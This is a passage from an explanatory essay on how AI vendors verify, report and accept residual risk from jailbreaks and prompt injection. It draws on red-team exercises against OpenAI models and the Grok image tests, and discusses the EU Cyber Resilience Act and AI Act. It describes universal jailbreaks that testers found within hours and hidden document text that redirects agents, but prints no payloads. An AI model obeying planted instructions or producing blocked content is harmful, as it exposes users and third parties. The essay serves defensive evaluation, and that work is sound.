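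According to OpenAI, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably lose their account before finishing. This prediction wasn't tested, because the institute worked with the bans turned off. It also assumes that the attacker can't spread the work over many accounts.

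The same post describes a shorter exercise in which CAISI, the US government centre, found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI could take control of the agent's session about half the time by combining them with an attack on the model. OpenAI writes that it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day but doesn't mention a retest by CAISI. A retest would have needed only a few tries, because the attack had worked so often.

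### The fix that the institute couldn't confirm

Even with privileged access, a tester can't confirm a fix if the vendor provides the wrong version. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, the institute tested its safeguards against cyber misuse and found a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop and produced forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify whether the final configuration worked because of what OpenAI calls "a configuration issue in the version provided".

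The fix may have worked. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing that the check was incomplete, which nobody outside the two organisations would otherwise have known. But it released the model without the institute's confirmation, and customers have no better evidence that the fix works than if the institute had never retested.

At the end of the card's next section, OpenAI writes that the final configuration blocked "all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from these campaigns". The campaigns are separate tests by outside red teams, so this sentence doesn't cover the institute's jailbreak. It also leaves out any findings that OpenAI judged less severe or couldn't verify, and it doesn't give the number of jailbreaks or how many times anyone tried each one.

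Another outside tester, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release copies of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the model OpenAI released. It plans to repeat the tests on the released model.

### New jailbreaks in every round

For GPT-5.6, the institute could again read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and it saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round up to the time of writing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, and the jailbreaks didn't appear to make the model less capable.

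OpenAI writes that, as of launch, it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" the institute reported. This is a slightly weaker claim than the one it makes about four private red-teaming organisations, all of whose findings it says it mitigated before launch. The institute expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks. Even after the two teams had cooperated for weeks, the fixes addressed individual findings and left the class of flaw open, as the fixes to Copilot for Word did.

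An ordinary attacker would have found the work much harder. OpenAI notes that testers could see the classifier's labels, which real attackers can't, and so could look for weak points more systematically than through the public product. The institute's results therefore don't show how often outsiders succeed. They are better evidence of whether the latest repair made the next jailbreak hard to find, and finding it took only a few hours.

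OpenAI also publishes a before-and-after test of the best universal jailbreak its own automated search had found. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly affected its ability. With the early safeguards on, the attacker could solve 10.0% of the tasks, and after further mitigations, 0%.

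The comparison is well designed, because the run without blocking confirms that the jailbreak still works on the underlying model. But OpenAI ran it on only one jailbreak, which it already knew about. OpenAI also reports the 0% without the number of tasks, which a reader would need to calculate an upper bound on the true rate.

### Journalists retest Grok

Outsiders can sometimes learn a lot without special access. In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. After a worldwide outcry, Musk's social network X announced restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people in pictures (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). xAI had called the problem an isolated lapse that it was urgently fixing (Malwarebytes, 2026, *Grok continues producing sexualized images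 after promised fixes*).

Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with a series of prompts, dozens in total according to Malwarebytes. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February, reports that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing as many sexualized images. But the separate Grok chatbot still made them, even when the reporters warned that the people shown didn't consent, were vulnerable or would be humiliated. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, adds that the reporters tried similar requests on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused.

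The journalists wanted to find out whether a member of the public could still get such images, and a single image was enough to answer that. They didn't need to know which model had answered or whether the restrictions had reached their accounts. The refusals from the other three chatbots offer a rough comparison and suggest that a vendor could have blocked these requests. If Grok had refused every time, the journalists would have learned much less.

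The Reuters result also isn't clear proof that the fix failed. Reuters describes the restrictions as limits on Grok's public output, and that output did change. Perhaps X never meant the restrictions to apply to the chatbot. xAI could have cleared this up, but it didn't address Reuters' detailed questions and repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

Public tests and vendors' claims often seem to conflict because they cover different things. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK institute, describes a model that his team took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The vendor had put its effort into preventing biological misuse. It could truthfully call the model robust in its system card on the same day that someone posted a screenshot of the model misbehaving.

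Regulators can press for answers that journalists can't get. CP24's *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026) reports that California's attorney general opened an investigation in January and that Ofcom, the British regulator, began a formal investigation of X. According to Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*, 35 US state attorneys general asked xAI to explain its measures for preventing such images, and California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter. With a description of those measures, Reuters would at least have known which parts of the product to test.

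### A "Resolved" report that its author couldn't check

In *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (2026), which appears on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, independent researcher Adam Uzonyi describes a case in which he couldn't even tell whether there had been a leak. He says that during ordinary use ChatGPT gave him what looked like another person's medical information. It could have been a real file from another user's account, or the model could have made it up (a hallucination), as models can invent convincing records with names and dates.

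Reviewers closed the researcher's first report as "Not reproducible" and marked his second as a duplicate. After he sent a third, they reopened the case. They told him that a wider internal review had validated an underlying technical issue that "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI rated the report P1, the highest priority, and paid $2,000. Bugcrowd now lists it as "Resolved".

This is one claimant's account, and it is inconsistent on the most important point. In his abstract, Uzonyi writes that OpenAI confirmed the data were real and belonged to another user. Further down, he writes that OpenAI confirmed neither, and acknowledged only that he had seen unexpected output that appeared to contain sensitive information unrelated to his conversation. He treats the detail in the text as a sign that it was genuine, but this is weak evidence because a model can easily produce detail.

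Uzonyi's argument about retesting is stronger. He didn't know what had triggered the output, so he couldn't reproduce it or conclude anything from its later absence. If a leak like this occurred once in 10,000 conversations, he would need about 30,000 conversations without one to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen. OpenAI didn't tell him what it had changed, and only OpenAI could compare the text with its stored files. He reasonably recommends that vendors make this comparison before they close such a report as not reproducible.

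### What a vendor could release

The vendor could remove most of these doubts without publishing a payload or explaining how its filters work.

| Information | Question it answers | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A label on each answer that changes whenever the model, system prompt or filters do | Which version answered? | Slight, since it shows when to try old attacks again |
| The dates of the release, and whether the reporter's account has it | Has the fix arrived? | Slight |
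| Whether the vendor has restricted the reporter's account | Did the vendor block the attack or the tester? | High if everyone can see it, so only for known reporters |
| The number of runs and successes on the old and new versions | Was it a fix or chance? | Very little without the payload |
| Who retested the fix, and on which version | Has anyone outside the company confirmed it? | None |
| For a suspected leak, whether the text matched stored data | Was it a leak or a hallucination? | None, if the vendor doesn't repeat the text |

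Vendors already release some of this. OpenAI told Tenable when its fix had reached 1% of users and when it had reached all of them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can't learn how any of the jailbreaks work from those two figures. Adding the number of tests would make the figures more useful without helping an attacker.

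Vendors should share the classifier's labels, the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy only with trusted testers. An attacker who could see the labels could adjust a prompt until the label changed, and could use the reasoning or the policy wording in a similar way. A vendor can confirm that a filter now blocks the reported payload without explaining how the filter recognises it.

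A temporary test account is probably the most useful thing a vendor could give a reporter. It would have access to the old and new versions, be exempt from automatic bans, and allow a few thousand runs of the reported payload and its variants. The payload itself would pose little risk, since the reporter already has it, but the vendor would have to monitor how people used the account. OpenAI already gives its private red teams something similar, a connection that it says mirrors the product's behaviour.

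A reporter would still have to trust that the test account ran the same system as the public product. They could catch an honest mistake by comparing the version label in the test account with the one in their ordinary account, perhaps including the kind of mistake that kept the institute from checking GPT-5.5. The comparison wouldn't expose a vendor that deliberately attached the wrong label, so an important fix also needs an outside tester who can inspect the live system's configuration.

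## Who may accept the remaining risk, and on what terms

Even after an outside tester has confirmed a fix, the attack may still work once in a few hundred tries. Somebody then has to decide whether to keep the product running, and often it shouldn't be the person who closes the report.

### Authority over the harm

NIST's *Acceptable Risk*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines acceptable risk as residual risk within the appetite and tolerance an organisation has set for itself. One official decides whether a US government system can run. NIST's *authorizing official* describes that person as having the authority to "formally assume responsibility" for running a system at an acceptable level of risk.

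Accepting a risk means little without the power to act on it. Suppose a support engineer closes the report about the doctored CV and marks the remaining risk "accepted". She can't switch off the scoring feature, restrict what it does or compensate anyone it harms, so her entry shows only that she has closed the report.

The owner also needs some standing to decide for the people who would be hurt. If a doctored CV gets through, the recruiter wastes an interview and an honest candidate misses out on one without ever knowing, while the vendor probably loses nothing. An older NIST draft, reproduced in OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix B*, has the official explicitly accept risk to individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as to the agency. Unlike a government official, a software company can't claim a public mandate to accept risk on other people's behalf.

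The vendor can accept the risk of its own losses. The recruiter can do the same, provided the vendor has explained what risk remains and the recruiter could turn the feature off. A recruiter who has seen only the word "Resolved" hasn't accepted any risk. Nobody has asked the candidate, so the vendor and the recruiter have to keep the risk to the candidate low, and the law may set how low it must be.

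### A sum that gives one success a month

If a service summarises ten million documents a month and one in 100,000 contains hidden instructions, it faces 100 attacks a month. If 1% of them succeed, the service averages one successful attack a month. About 37% of months would have none, and about 26% would have two or more.

The expected harm is the expected number of successful attacks multiplied by the cost of each. If hidden text is expected to make the service email a customer's private file to a stranger once a month, and each leak costs £20,000, the expected harm is £20,000 a month. The owner could compare that with the cost of a better filter, or with what the service earns.

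The share of documents that carry an attack is the least reliable number in the calculation. The vendor can estimate this share only from the attacks it notices, and it is more likely to miss the ones that work.

The calculation fails when attackers learn which payloads work. Suppose one payload in 100 works every time and the other 99 never do. Attackers who don't know which one works get about one success from 100 documents. But anyone with an ordinary account can first try all 100 payloads on their own files, then send only the one that works. Their 100 documents then produce 100 successes, even though testing all the payloads still gives a 1% success rate. Attackers with a reliable payload would probably also send more than 100 documents.

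The 1% describes the vendor's collection of payloads and may be a poor guide to next month's, because attackers test payloads to find ones that work. An insurer can multiply rates in this way for burst pipes because nobody is testing pipes to find out which ones will burst. How quickly the vendor notices a working payload can matter more than the 1%. If the vendor blocks the payload after one day of a 30-day month, it succeeds about three times instead of 100.

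The vendor can also reduce the cost of a successful attack. Suppose that it removes the service's access to email and the user's other files, so that hidden text can only make the summary wrong, and that a wrong summary costs £200 on average.

| What the service can do | Cost of one success | One success a month | 100 successes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all the user's files and send email | £20,000 | £20,000 | £2 million |
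| Read one document and display a summary | £200 | £200 | £20,000 |

With the narrower permissions, a month in which attackers have a reliable payload causes no more loss than an ordinary month did before. To get the same hundredfold reduction from a filter, the vendor would have to cut the attack success rate to 0.01%, and a tester would need about 30,000 runs without a successful attack to demonstrate it. One new payload could then undo the filter's gain, but no payload can use an email function that the service no longer has.

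### The NCSC's suitability test

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks developers can't remove the weakness from current models. If a system's security can't tolerate the risk that remains, he writes, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs". To judge the possible harm, he suggests assuming the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use, then asking what the worst outcome would be.

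A company library might use a model to summarise trade magazines so that staff can choose which articles to read. The model has no tools and sees only published text. An attacker in full control of it could make someone read a dull article or skip a useful one. The company could accept that even if every attack succeeded, so it hardly needs to measure how often attacks succeed.

An agent that reads and pays suppliers' invoices for an accounts department fails the test, because anyone can send an invoice and an attacker with direct access to the payment tool could transfer any amount to any account. Even an attack success rate of 0.1% would offer little reassurance, since one payment might be £80,000 and the attacker could reuse the same payload the following week.

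The department could still use the model to copy the supplier, amount and invoice number into a form. Ordinary code would then pay only accounts already on file, and only amounts that match a purchase order. A person would approve new suppliers. Hidden text might still cause confusion about which order an invoice belongs to, but it couldn't direct money to an unapproved account. The redesigned use probably passes, though it requires some clerical work that the department had hoped to avoid.

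David C gives no threshold, and "may" leaves room for argument. The CV scorer is a harder case than either of these, because the recruiter might tolerate a rate of wrong scores that the rejected candidates would not.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and a flaw nobody can remove

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Where applicable, and based on a risk assessment, makers must supply products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", according to the European Union's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*. This duty and most of the others apply from 11 December 2027, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a briefing by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

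The European Commission reads the requirement less strictly than its literal wording, which could ban any assistant that opens strangers' documents, since its maker knows that hidden instructions sometimes work. Its *FAQs on the CRA* quote the Act's definition of an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use "under practical operational conditions". Whether a flaw meets the definition depends on the product, including the access an attacker needs and any compensating controls. On that reading, the same weakness in a model could be exploitable in a summariser that sends email but not in one that code restricts to a single document. This is an inference from general rules, and no authority will have to apply the requirement before December 2027.

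A maker can't prevent a vulnerability from counting as "known" by keeping the report private. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft from March, explains that a vulnerability may count as known once a researcher has reported it confidentially, the maker's own tests have found it, or reliable media have covered it prominently. The maker gets a limited time to check whether the report is true and applies to its product.

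The draft also limits who may accept the remaining risk. It acknowledges that cybersecurity risk can't be eliminated entirely, but it measures residual risk against a legal threshold, an "appropriate level of cybersecurity" for the product's intended and foreseeable use. The maker's own risk tolerance is irrelevant, which is almost the reverse of the NIST definition. The maker can't transfer the risk to users either. If no measure deals with a risk adequately, the maker may have to change the product's design, remove a function or narrow its intended purpose, and cost alone doesn't justify leaving the risk untreated.

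The Commission published the final guidance on 27 July 2026. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security firm SCHUTZWERK, finds the same approach to residual risk there. In its example, a maker can't replace authentication on a product's control interface with an instruction to operate the product only in trusted networks. By the same logic, a warning to be careful with outside documents couldn't replace code that stops an assistant from emailing their contents. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) welcomes greater flexibility for makers in managing vulnerabilities, so the draft may be stricter than the final text on some points. Neither version is binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

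Different rules apply to flaws discovered after release. The maker must "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay" in relation to the risk they pose, but the *FAQs on the CRA* explain that this doesn't require a patch for each one. Remedies can include advice on how to disable the affected feature. In one example, the maker of a router that contains a faulty software library but never calls its functions may document the fault and remove the library in the next regular release. In another, attackers can remotely run their own code on a smart home hub, and the maker may have to supply a patch immediately. A prompt injection flaw that lets hidden text unlock the front door is closer to the hub example, unless code blocks every harmful action, which makes it closer to the router example.

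An update can make a product subject again to the stricter rule for new products. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) explains that a product counts as newly placed on the market after a "substantial modification". SCHUTZWERK notes that this depends on whether the change affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the purpose for which the maker assessed the product, rather than on the size of the change. A security update that lowers risk and keeps the same purpose generally isn't substantial. Adding a new model with access to email might be, and the maker would then have to consider every prompt injection report it had already received.

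Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, including in products sold before that date. The first warning is due within 24 hours of the maker becoming aware of the exploitation, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The duty applies even if the maker has decided to accept the flaw. According to SCHUTZWERK, the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, has clarified that publishing an exploit doesn't trigger the duty without evidence that someone has used it. A demonstration like Måløy's worm therefore wouldn't trigger it by itself.

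The Act doesn't cover every AI product. According to another law firm's guide, CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, the Act excludes a standalone web application that people only open in a browser. It does cover an installed word processor, along with any remote processing that the maker developed and the program needs for one of its functions. The CV scorer probably falls outside the Act if the recruiter uses it only through a website.

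### The AI Act's "acceptable" residual risk

The CV scorer does fall under a different EU law, the AI Act, which treats software as high-risk if it filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, must be "judged to be acceptable".

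The sentence doesn't specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable. In practice the provider judges first, because the duty is its own, and a regulator may disagree later. But before accepting a risk, the provider must follow the order set out in Article 9. It must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and give the organisations that use the system the information they need. A vendor that left the scorer able to send invitations, and accepted the resulting risk because its filter was good, would have trouble showing that it had followed this order.

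Article 9 also requires the provider to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. This is close to defining a fix as a measured drop below an agreed limit, though the Act sets no figure. The relevant risks are those to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the provider must consider harm to the candidate who loses an interview as well as to the recruiter who pays for the software.

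These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruiting, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys. The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act left the overlap between the two laws to possible further guidance.

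### What an acceptance record should hold

Both laws require makers to document their risk assessments. SCHUTZWERK recommends a register that links each threat to the part of the product it affects, the measure against it, evidence that the measure works, the decision about the remaining risk and what the maker has told users. For a prompt injection report, the record also needs an exact version, because a model update can undo the result, and an expiry date. This is how it might look for the invented summariser:

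| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Hidden text in a document changes figures in its summary. Reported on 2 September 2026 |
| Measured bound | Reported file: 0 successes in 299 runs, so below 1% with 95% confidence. Strongest file found since: 9 in 300, so below about 5% |
| Versions | Identifiers of the model, system prompt and filter, the reasoning setting, and the test date of 28 September |
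| Controls | Code prevents the summariser from opening other files, sending messages or loading images from outside sites. Tested with a script in place of the model |
| Remaining harm | A false summary. Customers' staff bear it, and so does anyone who relies on their work |
| Rejected alternative | Code that copies every figure from the source. Estimated at four months' work, to be reconsidered at expiry |
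| Owner | The head of document products, who can switch the feature off |
| Notice to customers | Sent on 5 October, with instructions for turning off summaries of outside documents |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 |
| Events that reopen it | A new model, tool or permission; a file that works in more than 10% of runs; evidence that anyone has used the attack; a customer who uses summaries for medical or legal decisions |

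Some of the events in the last row have nothing to do with the software. The success rate could stay at 3% while a hospital starts using the summaries for discharge letters, a use the owner's decision did not cover.

If the product falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the owner should also note when the vendor became reasonably certain that someone had exploited the flaw. The 24-hour reporting deadline runs from that time, and the EU's reporting platform doesn't yet record that time for exploited vulnerabilities, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

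### What "fixed", "mitigated" and "accepted" commit the vendor to

The three words are useful to customers only if each stands for a claim that could turn out to be false. No standard defines them exactly as below, so a vendor that adopts these definitions should publish them.

| Word | What the vendor commits to | What would show that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The stated attack or harm no longer occurs on the stated versions, or its rate is below the agreed limit | Someone reproduces the harm that code was meant to block, or measures a rate above the limit |
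| Mitigated | The attack is rarer or less harmful by a stated amount, and the vendor will keep the measures that made it so | The rate or the harm rises above the stated figure, or someone removes a measure |
| Accepted | A named owner is running the product with a stated risk until a stated date | The date passes, or a listed event occurs, and nobody reviews the decision |

Calling a risk "accepted" doesn't commit the vendor to changing the product, so anyone who uses the term should name who accepted the risk. When a vendor writes "accepted risk" in a notice to customers, it may mean only that its own managers are content with the risk.

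One report often needs more than one of the words "fixed", "mitigated" and "accepted". For the summariser, the vendor might write: "Fixed: the summariser can no longer load images from outside sites, so hidden text can't send data out that way. Mitigated: the reported file changed 24 of 200 summaries before our update and none of 299 since. Accepted by our head of document products until 31 March 2027: other hidden text can still change a summary, and our strongest test file does so in about 3% of runs. Check important figures against the source, or turn off summaries of outside documents in the settings." This gives customers more to base a decision on than "Resolved" would.

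### Acceptance as a way to avoid repair

Many security engineers distrust risk acceptance because they have seen managers use it to put off fixes. Filling in a form takes an hour and redesigning a feature takes months, so a manager with a deadline will fill in the form and renew the acceptance when it expires. By the third renewal, the original owner has moved to another job and nobody remembers why the design change was too expensive. If customers or outsiders bear the loss, the vendor has little reason to stop renewing.

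The danger is greatest for flaws that the vendor could repair. With the simulated clicks in Claude's Chrome extension, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic was preparing a fix or had accepted the risk.

People who defend acceptance reply that refusing to record it doesn't repair anything. The product keeps running with the same flaw, but the flaw has no owner, measured rate or review date. NHIMG's *Risk Acceptance*, an industry glossary entry, describes acceptance as a governance decision and "not a refusal to act", with conditions that trigger a review. The objectors say they rarely see acceptance done this well.

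The terms of acceptance can make it harder for a vendor to avoid fixing a flaw. The vendor can allow acceptance only for the part of a flaw that ordinary code can't block, which would have excluded the simulated clicks. It can also require a fresh search for attacks and approval from someone outside the product team before each renewal, so that renewing takes more than a signature. Publishing the number of renewals would let customers see when a temporary acceptance has lasted for years.

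None of this does much to help a candidate who lost an interview to someone with a doctored CV. She won't see the record and can't turn the feature off. The recruiter could protect her by having a person read the CVs that the model scored low, but the recruiter bought the software to avoid that work.
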